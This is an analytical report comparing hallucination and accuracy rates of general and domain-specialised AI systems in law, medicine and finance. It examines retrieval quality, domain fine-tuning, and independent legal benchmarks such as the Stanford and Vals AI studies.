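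| System | GDPR, original questions | Civil code, original questions | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Keyword search + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| Keyword search + Llama | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| Meaning search + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |
| Meaning search + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
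| Meaning search + Llama | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |

Most hallucinated answers contained only one hallucinated claim. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on the original GDPR questions. Only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated, but a fifth of its answers contained at least one.

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held on the expert's questions, and Llama remained the weakest model overall. But keyword search with GPT-5, their most robust system on the original questions, went from 8.3% on those to 33.8% on the civil code, so a firm that chose it based on the first test would have made a poor choice for civil code questions.

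The systems again hallucinated on questions with false premises. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems explained how to comply with it. On the expert's 26 false-premise GDPR questions, hallucination rates ranged from 11.5% to 53.9%. The original set had only 13 such questions across both laws, too few to support strong conclusions.

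All these figures are approximate because software did the grading. A companion paper, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), compared the software's verdicts with a legal expert's. The software caught only one of the seven GDPR claims that contradicted the law. The August paper also gives "strict" rates that count only contradictions, and some of these are higher than the ordinary rates. That should be impossible if every contradiction also counts as a hallucination, so the strict rates deserve little weight.

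None of the eight systems is a commercial product, and much better models are now available, so the study doesn't establish how often CoCounsel or Lexis+ errs today. It does show that having the whole law in the library is not enough to prevent errors.

### When the search returns the wrong text

Experiments suggest that a failed search can do harm, because the model often doesn't ignore the results and answer as it would have without them.

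Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B on 200 medical questions, with and without a typical search system, and eighteen medical experts judged the results. Only 22% of the top 16 passages the search returned were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. With search, GPT-4o's factuality score for whole answers fell from 68% to 62%, while Llama's fell by one point. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39% of the time, compared with 47% without search. These results partly support Oermann's suspicion that retrieval can make medical answers worse, although both models are old.

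Retrieved passages that are nearly right harm accuracy the most. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving it to a model with the question and telling the model to decline if the passage held no answer. The more likely the model was to answer anyway, the more distracting the passage. When they put a highly distracting passage in the prompt alongside one that contained the right answer, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across seven open models.

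In one example, a small model, Falcon-3-3B, was asked which movie features Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but the model gave it as the answer.

Better search does not remove this problem. When Amiraz and colleagues added a second ranking step to improve the results, the irrelevant passages near the top became more distracting on average. This makes sense, because an irrelevant passage has to look much like an answer to rank highly in a good search system. In law, such a passage might come from a ruling on the same issue in the wrong state.

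Search can also make a model less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information for a definite answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without search and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Much of that drop is desirable, since the point of searching is to answer more questions. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined. They also made errors when the text was sufficient, so even perfect search would not have eliminated errors. Still, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text, often because they had learned the answer in training.

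### Why the better search can lose

A simple formula combines these results:

error rate = r × e1 + (1 − r) × e2

Here r is the fraction of searches that find the right document, e1 is the error rate when the search finds it, and e2 is the error rate when it doesn't. e1 includes errors from misreading the document, and e2 includes errors from guessing or relying on a distracting passage.

| | System A | System B |
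|---|---|---|
| Right document found (r) | 80% | 65% |
| Error rate when found (e1) | 5% | 3% |
| Error rate when not found (e2) | 50% | 30% |
| Errors per 100 questions, document found | 4 | 1.95 |
| Errors per 100 questions, document not found | 10 | 10.5 |
| Overall error rate | 14% | about 12.5% |

System B is more accurate than System A, even though it fails to find the right document much more often. It handles those failures better and makes fewer mistakes with the documents it finds. System A would have to find the right document more than 83% of the time to match System B's accuracy. A specialized product with an excellent library and an older model could be in System A's position.

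If System B used System A's search but kept its own e1 and e2, its error rate would fall to 8.4%. A buyer might hope for a similar gain from connecting a licensed library to a general model.

Refusals also lower e2 if they replace wrong answers. Joren and colleagues decided when a model should decline by combining its stated confidence with a separate check on whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. The share of correct answers among the questions the models still answered rose by 2 to 10%.

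Search quality can matter more than the choice of model. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) contains 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each based on one passage in a handbook for judges. Butler and Butler tested three search models with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

| Search model | Right passage found | Correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct answers, GPT-5.2 |
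|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Changing the search model moved accuracy by up to 20 points, while changing the language model moved it by 2 points at most. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval limits how accurate many legal systems can be. They disclose that they founded the company that makes Kanon 2, the winning search model. They also worded their questions to share as few words as possible with the right passages, which makes the search unusually difficult. They compared two frontier language models of similar strength, which is a weak test of how much the language model matters. The difference between language models might have been much larger if they had included one of the small models that Das and colleagues used.

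These figures also show that a model can often answer correctly when the search misses the intended passage. With OpenAI's search model, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not receive the intended passage on 48 questions but gave only 23 wrong answers. Even if all 23 were among those 48 questions, e2 would be 48%. Other passages in the handbook may have contained the answer, or the model may have been able to answer without the handbook.

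If e1 and e2 had stayed the same when Gemini switched from OpenAI's search model to Kanon 2, the two results would imply an e1 of about −2%, which is impossible. With only 100 questions, this could be chance. But a better search probably also lowers e2, because when it misses the best passage, it may still return the second best. So the formula is useful for thinking about how two systems differ, but less reliable for predicting what will happen when a vendor upgrades its search.

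### Whose search is better?

Models should still search rather than answer from memory, because search is the only practical way to give them yesterday's ruling or a client's contract. Walters and colleagues built their test from facts that had changed after the models' training, such as drug labels, company figures and footballers' clubs. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search. With search, about 92% of the answers it gave were correct. Across the full group of models, search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 points.

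The legal tools in the Stanford study hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without search. In at least one comparison, clinical products that search a medical library made fewer severe errors than general models.

How much search helps depends on what the model has already learned. Kim and colleagues built a medical system that rewrites search queries and filters out irrelevant passages. All nine models they tested on medical exam questions did better with it than with ordinary search. But the gains over using no search shrank as the models got stronger, and the two best models gained nothing. Exam questions mostly cover established medicine, which strong models have already learned, so these results may not apply to questions about newer information, such as a drug approved last month.

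Since general models can search the web too, a vendor has to show that its product's search is better. One plausible advantage is that a product can give the model full passages. The software around a model can change how often it relies on search previews alone. With OpenAI's web search, GPT-5.6 Luna relied on the short previews in the search results, without opening a page, 54% of the time. When Walters and colleagues gave the same model their own search tools and a fixed list of results, that figure fell to 10%. Across all the models with those tools, answers based only on previews were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

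A search system built for one field can be simple, and a more elaborate one may not be better. On the GDPR questions in their companion paper, Das and colleagues found that keyword search retrieved 82% to 86% of the facts needed for a full answer, while meaning-based search retrieved 65% to 67%. The questions came from the text of the law and probably shared much of its vocabulary. Butler and Butler avoided such overlap and found large differences between meaning-based search models. A data protection lawyer who types the statute's own terms and a client who describes the problem in everyday words may therefore need different search systems, even when the answer is in the same article of the law.

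## Does training a model on one field make it more accurate?

Training a model on one field usually makes it somewhat better at that field's standard tasks, but the gain is often smaller than the difference between an older general model and a newer one. The training can also make the model fabricate information more often.

This evidence applies only to products whose vendor has fine-tuned the model, not to those that add search and instructions to an unmodified one. The two can be hard to tell apart. A blog post by the software vendor Respan, *clinical ai hallucination*, gives second-hand scores from a test of clinical work. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and a ChatGPT workspace for clinicians built on GPT-5.4 scored 59.0. Those scores don't show whether OpenAI retrained the model or only changed the tools and instructions around it.

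### How training helps and hurts

A model trained on cardiology notes should get better at reading cardiologists' abbreviations and at writing a discharge letter in the usual order. It may also learn facts that were too rare in general text for it to remember, such as the dose of an unusual drug.

MedGemma, Google's medical version of its open model Gemma 3, averaged 78.5% on the psychiatric tests in *PsychiatryBench*, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders and scored 87.4% on multiple-choice questions. But it trailed the leading general models on open-ended tasks, scoring 81.7% on management plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, while they reached about 96%.

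Training on one field can make a model less accurate because the examples usually show complete, confident answers. If few of them show an expert declining to answer, the model may learn to guess. Changing the model's weights can also weaken skills it already had, such as following instructions. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on medical tasks in *Medmarks* and noticed that small models and medically tuned ones were more likely to ignore instructions about answer format. The researchers had to write grading software that accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

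A fine-tuned model also ages with its base, and the vendor has to repeat the training to move to a newer one.

In 2023, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a finance model with 50 billion weights. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on financial and general text, so there is no version without the financial text to compare it with. If GPT-4 beats it, the cause could be GPT-4's size or training methods, so the result would not show whether the financial text helped. Li and Liu (2026) also observe in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* that evaluations of financial models from that period mostly measured fluency, accuracy or benchmark scores, and rarely hallucination.

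Early medical models often started from small open models. BioMistral-7B was a version of Mistral 7B, and OpenBioLLM started from Llama 3. Their developers commonly tested them on published medical licensing questions, even though the models might have seen those questions in training. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) compared biomedical and general models on medical data they had not seen and found no advantage for the biomedical ones.

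### Invented figures in financial summaries

Li and Liu's own experiment shows how fine-tuning can cause hallucinations. They trained two financial versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open general model with 7 billion weights. They trained the first on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, such as earnings summaries. They trained the second on those examples plus about 500 examples of financial questions and explanations and 2,000 examples of calculation.

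All three models then summarized 240 financial texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Software checked each summary for three kinds of unsupported content, from the easiest to detect to the hardest.

| Unsupported content | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on questions and calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
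| Amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Claims about trends, such as "revenue increased" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

Li and Liu conclude that financial training made hallucination worse at all three levels, but their figures show this only for the first two. At the third level, the original model has the highest hallucination rate. They say the software wrongly flagged faithful paraphrases, such as "remained stable", and that the original model's true rate was near zero in a sample they inspected. This is plausible, but it means the software was unreliable at that level, so the third-level figures can't support a conclusion in either direction.

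The software also made mistakes with currency amounts, flagging the original model for figures it had correctly copied from annual reports. The most convincing result therefore comes from the 120 texts that contained no absolute amounts, where any sum of money in the summary had to be invented. The original model invented a sum in 0.8% of these summaries, the first financial version in 96.7% and the second in 90.0%.

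One of the texts reported that a company's data center revenue had risen 142%. The original model repeated this correctly. The first financial version left it out and reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million, none of which was in the text. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of that version's summaries. It had apparently learned to include certain figures in financial summaries, whether or not they were in the source.

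The same training improved other skills. On an automatically scored five-point scale, the first financial version rose from 3.8 to 4.9 at extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 at extracting risk factors, while its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A separate version trained only on calculation examples came within 1% of the right result on 16 of 50 financial calculations, while the original model did so on none. A vendor that tested only extraction and arithmetic would have missed the decline in summaries.

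Li and Liu also argue that learning to calculate made the model invent currency amounts more often. To test whether additional training alone could explain the increase, they trained another model only on 3,500 examples of financial writing. It invented amounts in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version trained with calculation examples. But the comparison is weak because the writing-only model often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything.

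The experiment used an old, small model and a few thousand examples, and none of the calculation examples taught the model when to leave a number out. A company with better data might avoid the problem. The result is a reason to test a finance model on documents that lack the expected figures, but it is weak evidence of how often commercial finance models invent figures.

### The medical hallucination benchmark

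General models hallucinated much less often than medical ones in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), which tested seven general and four medical models on seven tasks. The median share of responses free of hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, while medical models such as MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

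The two groups differed in much more than medical training. An earlier version of the paper lists the general models as o1-preview, o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three Gemini models, all released between May 2024 and February 2025. It lists the medical models as PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B. All three are based on LLaMA, a family of open models that Meta first released in 2023, and the last two have 13 billion weights each. The researchers mostly compared recent products of the largest AI companies with small models built on an older base. They didn't list LLaMA or Gemma without medical training, so the result can't show whether medical training made those models better or worse.

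The tasks, which came from a benchmark called Med-HALT, may also have favored large models. Three of them test reasoning, such as whether the model can identify a nonsensical question or a multiple-choice question with no right option. The other four test recall of details from PubMed, a database of medical papers, such as the web address that goes with a title. A larger model can memorize more of these details, but few doctors need a model to recall them, since any search tool can look them up.

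The researchers argue that reasoning ability and broad knowledge protect against hallucination better than narrow training does. Some of their other results fit this. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step, its score rose above 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Training on more medical text might do little to fix such errors.

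In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (June 2026) repeated the 76.6% and 51.3% figures and suggested that medical training can cause overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely and then handles new cases badly. They did not run a new test of this, so their review shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. They also wrote in their abstract that step-by-step prompting gives "up to 86.4% hallucination reduction", but the original study found that it reduced hallucinations, by any amount, in 86.4% of the comparisons.

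Two other studies add some support. *MedVH* tested models that interpret medical images and found that medical models fine-tuned on small datasets hallucinated more than general ones, despite doing better on standard medical tasks. Li and Liu's financial models similarly improved at extraction but got worse at summaries. *MedHallu* (2025) used 10,000 medical questions to test whether models could spot false answers. When the researchers supplied the relevant knowledge, general models could outperform medically tuned ones. This matters for products that search a library, because the search may supply much of what the medical training was meant to teach.

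### Comparing a model with its own base

The choice of prompt can bias even a comparison between a specialized model and the model it started from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with their base models and found that researchers could substantially overestimate the benefit of medical training if they chose the best prompt for the medical model and used the same prompt for its base. A related paper, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found this effect in models with 7 or 8 billion weights and in those with 70 billion. Seemingly trivial changes in wording altered the scores.

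Warner and colleagues made newer comparisons in May 2026, mostly using each benchmark's original or standard prompts. They left out older medical models, which they considered severely outdated. The table shows each model's win rate, a measure of how often it outscored the other models, on tasks with checkable answers.

| Base model | Medical version | Win rate, base | Win rate, medical version |
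|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 32.1% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Five of the six medical versions beat their bases, but two of the gains are doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, AntAngelMed has a win rate of 48.9% and its base, Ling Flash 2.0, has 48.7%, which would make them practically equal. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem before answering, and its base is not, so some or all of its gain may come from reasoning instead of medical training. The three MedGemma results are the clearest evidence that medical training helped.

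Physicians who rated answers to open-ended medical questions also found a benefit. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which describes MedGemma, they judged 18.5% of Gemma 3 4B's answers inaccurate, compared with 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's. This suggests that medical training reduced inaccurate answers by about a sixth. The result is more direct evidence of reliability than a win rate because it measures how often answers are wrong.

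Larger models have also gained. On open-ended tasks graded by LLM judges, Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 56.8%, compared with 51.6% for its base model. It came third, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In law, Harvey reported that training raised the open model GLM-5.1's score by six points on the company's own benchmark.

Medical training can also make up for a model's smaller size. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion weights, outperformed two much larger general models, GLM-4.5 Air (106 billion) and MiniMax M2 (230 billion). But Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of about the same size as Baichuan-M2, scored slightly higher on tasks with checkable answers, by 55.9% to 55.2%. Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on open-ended tasks, by 47.6% to 41.3%.

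Warner and colleagues expect that training the best general models on medicine would improve them further. Their results can't confirm this, because the medical models they tested were built from open models, while the five that scored highest on tasks with checkable answers were closed general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

The choice of base model can matter more than medical training. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general reasoning model about the same size as MedGemma 4B, had a win rate of 48.3%, about 16 points above Gemma 3 4B. Medical training raised Gemma's win rate by fewer than 6 points. A hospital that had to run a small model on its own computers would have done better with Qwen3 4B Thinking than with MedGemma 4B, at least on tasks like these.

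## What independent tests show in law

In independent tests, specialized legal products did somewhat better than general models at citing sources, but little or no better at reaching the right answer when the general model could search the web. The evidence is thin and comes mainly from two studies, which collected their answers in spring 2024 and July 2025. Only the older study compared a general model with products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, the two companies that have long dominated legal research.

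### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of commercial legal research tools. They published a preprint in May 2024 and the journal article in 2025. They preregistered their 202 questions on March 22, 2024, filing them with a research registry before the test so that they couldn't choose questions afterward based on which ones the tools got wrong.

The questions were of four types. Eighty were general research questions, such as what the four factors of fair use are. Seventy depended on the court or the date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Twenty-two contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The last 30 tested recall of simple facts, such as who wrote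 an opinion.

The researchers pasted each question into a new chat with Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and, later, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They also sent the questions to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), which had no search access, and told it to answer precisely, cite case law, and not hedge unless absolutely necessary. One of three graders checked each reply by hand. A fourth grader relabeled 48 replies without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed 85% of the time.

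| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no search | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI was clearly better than GPT-4, but the evidence for the two Thomson Reuters products is weaker. GPT-4 answered more questions accurately than either of them. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left most questions without a usable answer. Magesh and colleagues found that when the Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

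Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary for a general audience, gives slightly higher figures than the journal article. It reports "more than 17%" for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI and "more than 34%" for Westlaw, while the counts in the article work out to 16.8% and 32.7%.

The same counts show how hallucination rates varied by type of question.

| Question type | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 Turbo |
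|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a court or date | 70 | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 30 | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

GPT-4 did worst on factual recall, as one would expect of a model answering from memory. Westlaw's hallucination rate on these questions was much lower, but almost entirely because it often failed to answer. Of its 30 replies, 23 were incomplete and only 2 were accurate, compared with 9 accurate replies from GPT-4 and 15 from Lexis+ AI. Overall, Westlaw hallucinated 21 fewer times than GPT-4, and factual recall accounts for 12 of those. On the questions that lawyers are more likely to ask, the gap between the two was modest.

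GPT-4 hallucinated less than Lexis+ AI and Westlaw on questions with false premises. It correctly handled both questions about the fictional Judge Wilgarten, which Lexis+ AI got wrong. There were only 22 false-premise questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results only partly support David Wong's argument that general models fail for lack of sources. Lexis+ AI had a large library and did far better than a model without one. But Westlaw's tool, which in principle also had access to every document it needed, hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

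Part of that difference comes from the length of the answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a single false statement, even one that had no bearing on the conclusion, so longer answers had more chances to fail. If every word carried the same risk and Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, its rate in the last column of the first table would have risen from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%. On this rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap.

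### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the preprint covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI to research primary law (statutes and court decisions), which was not its intended use. The company said in a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. A second complaint concerned fairness. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that the preprint quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's promise about hallucinations without mentioning that he had made it about the Westlaw tool, which the researchers had not tested.

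Both complaints were reasonable, but the researchers had a good excuse. They had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times, and Thomson Reuters had refused each time, granting access only after the preprint came out. They tested it between May 23 and 27, 2024. The tool that Thomson Reuters had called the right one answered more questions than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

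Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, then replied on behalf of Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study found a higher error rate partly because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

The study's data allow a partial check of whether unusual questions distorted the results. Customers presumably seldom ask false-premise questions about things like thefts of sunlight, or factual-recall questions like the year of a case. Without those two types, 150 questions remain, and Westlaw hallucinated on 56 of them (37%), slightly worse than its result on the full set.

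Dahn could still be right that customers ask easier questions within the remaining types. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions difficult and say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in ordinary use. Only the vendors know what their customers ask. Dahn may also define accuracy more leniently, since a grader who ignored minor false statements would pass many answers that the Stanford team failed. His post does not define accuracy or include the questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

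### Why the GPT-4 comparison has aged

The Stanford study found that legal products hallucinated less than one general model, tested in spring 2024 without search. It is often cited as evidence that legal products hallucinate less than general models do. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now use much newer models that can search the web. The legal products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second generation of Lexis+ AI soon after the test, and Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel Legal.

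The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge so that its answers would resemble those of the legal tools, and this probably affected the comparison too. Without that instruction, GPT-4 might have declined to answer some of the questions it got wrong.

Westlaw's tool appears to have run on GPT-4, so comparing the two roughly shows the effect of adding a publisher's legal library, search system and instructions to that model. Hallucinations fell from 43% to 33%, but accurate answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, because the product left more questions without a full answer. Lexis+ AI, from another vendor, did much better in the same year. A firm can't use either result to decide whether to buy CoCounsel or Claude in December 2026.

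### ChatGPT against three legal products

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is a more useful comparison because the general model could search. The study tested ChatGPT, in the Team version sold to businesses, against three products from smaller legal AI companies: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Vals AI, which evaluates AI systems, published it that October, using answers collected in the first three weeks of July. Law firms including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith contributed 200 US legal research questions with reference answers and sources. Vals AI later discarded one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. Experienced lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI.

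Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At least two graded each answer on three criteria:

- Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score. Graders gave 0 to 3 points for whether the answer was right and complete.
- Authoritativeness counted for 40%. Graders gave 0 to 3 points for whether the answer cited valid and relevant law, including the sources in the reference answer.
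- Appropriateness counted for 10%. Graders gave 0 to 2 points for whether a lawyer could send the answer to a colleague or client as it stood.

LawNext reports that Counsel Stack scored 81% on accuracy, Alexi 80%, ChatGPT 80%, Midpage 79% and the lawyers 71%. The legal products averaged 76% on authoritativeness, and ChatGPT scored 70%. All four AI products also beat the lawyers on appropriateness, and Counsel Stack had the highest score on every criterion. The AI products' weighted totals ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers.

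The legal products' lead over ChatGPT came mostly from their citations. Their average accuracy was the same as ChatGPT's, but they scored six points higher on citations, which count for 40% of the total, and this added 2.4 points to their overall score. With 199 questions, accuracy differences of a point or two are too small to rank the products.

An answer that reached the right conclusion with a minor error earned two points out of three, so a product could score 80% for accuracy by answering four questions in five perfectly and failing the fifth completely, or by making small mistakes in most of its answers. A firm would have to supervise these two products very differently. Partial credit also means that ChatGPT's 80% is not directly comparable with Lexis+ AI's 65% in the Stanford study, where one false statement was enough to fail an answer.

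ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal products' average on five of the ten question types and tied on a sixth. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, but ChatGPT's did not fall. One of these questions asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The answer was three, including Colorado, which was repealing its rule. ChatGPT found two of the three. None of the legal products found Colorado, and some found none of the three states.

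But ChatGPT cited only an article for that answer, not any state's law. Its sourcing was generally weak. It beat the legal products on authoritativeness only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it searched the open web while legal products often search only their own databases. It could also miss an official source that was free online. When asked where to find the federal campaign contribution limits for 2025–2026, it suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website. All three legal products gave the correct answer, though some did not cite the Federal Register, where the limits appear.

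The systems also differed in what they did when they could not find the right documents. This happened to ChatGPT on eight questions, the same number as Midpage. ChatGPT tended to say so and then answer from its training, which sometimes earned it partial credit. Alexi reported the problem on two questions. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned nothing on four questions and Midpage on three. ChatGPT's approach might suit a lawyer who plans to check every source, but a lawyer in a hurry would be safer with a product that stopped.

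The lawyers' low score should be read with some caution. Their answers were shorter and often left out parts of the reference answer, but they received fewer scores of zero than the AI products did. They could also read context better. One question asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers knew that this meant a sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they thought the question was about real estate. But AI products scored 80% to 100% on a question about the Federal Trade Commission's power over nonprofits, where the lawyers scored 18% because they barely explained the exceptions.

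### Who was missing

The study included none of the three largest legal research platforms. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. vLex agreed to enter its product, Vincent AI, but withdrew before publication, telling LawNext that the study was not designed for enterprise tools. A library as large as Westlaw's might have widened the gap in authoritativeness. It might also have produced a gap in accuracy, though the Stanford results are a reason not to assume that.

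The results may also be biased because vendors could withdraw at any time before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its scores made public. If vendors with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published average for legal products will be too high. OpenAI could also withdraw, but it was the only general vendor in the study, so its withdrawal could not have raised an average for general models.

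Other design choices could have helped either side. Each question came with an instruction about which body of law to search. This may have helped ChatGPT more than products with built-in filters, though nobody measured it. Vals AI asked single questions, without follow-ups or the products' built-in workflows, which are a large part of what legal vendors sell. It also discloses that at least one participant was its customer.

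Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that the questions did not include research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the most trouble. She was mildly surprised that ChatGPT did not look for proper legal sources first, and thought this might be easy for the AI companies to fix. Vals AI expected the six-point gap from July 2025 to narrow as more products adopted "deep research" features, which run many searches before answering. If they are right, the gap may already be smaller.

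### The February 2025 report

Vals AI's earlier report included no general model, so it doesn't show whether specialized products are more reliable than general ones. Vals AI tested CoCounsel, Vincent AI, Harvey Assistant and a product called Oliver on seven tasks other than legal research. The tasks were data extraction, questions about documents, summaries, redlining (marking changes to a contract), transcript analysis, chronologies, and research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from these tasks. An automated system graded the answers against reference answers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

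CoCounsel scored between 73.2% and 89.6% on the four tasks it entered, according to an article on Xira. The lawyers scored higher than the AI tools on EDGAR research, with 70.1%, and on redlining, with 79.7%. The tools were between 6 and 80 times faster than the lawyers. These figures show that legal products were already useful for handling documents in early 2025, but the report did not include general products, and a general model given the same documents might have scored as well. After the report came out, the most common request Vals AI received from buyers was to include general products.

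### When people use the tools

All of these tests graded the tool's own answer. In practice, a person edits that answer and may catch its mistakes or add new ones. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) tested this in a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or no AI.

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the students' work. They also made the students more productive on most tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The general model, o1-preview, added depth to the students' analysis but also led to some hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI produced roughly as many hallucinations as students who used no AI.

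This trial is probably the best evidence that a legal product can make a lawyer's finished work more reliable than a general model can. But it has the same weakness as the Stanford study, because o1-preview could not search the web. A trial that gave students a current general model with search would show whether the advantage came from the legal library or from having any sources at all.

### What 2026 has added

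The most prominent legal AI tests of 2026 came from vendors. None of them is an independent comparison of a leading legal product with current general models, so they don't fill the gap left by the Vals AI study.

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters published results from CoCoBench, its own test for CoCounsel Legal. According to Alexander, more than 100 legal experts have contributed to its hundreds of tasks. Each task has a realistic request, supporting documents and a reference answer that attorneys wrote and reviewed. Software grades every run, and experienced attorneys also judge whether the work is correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use.

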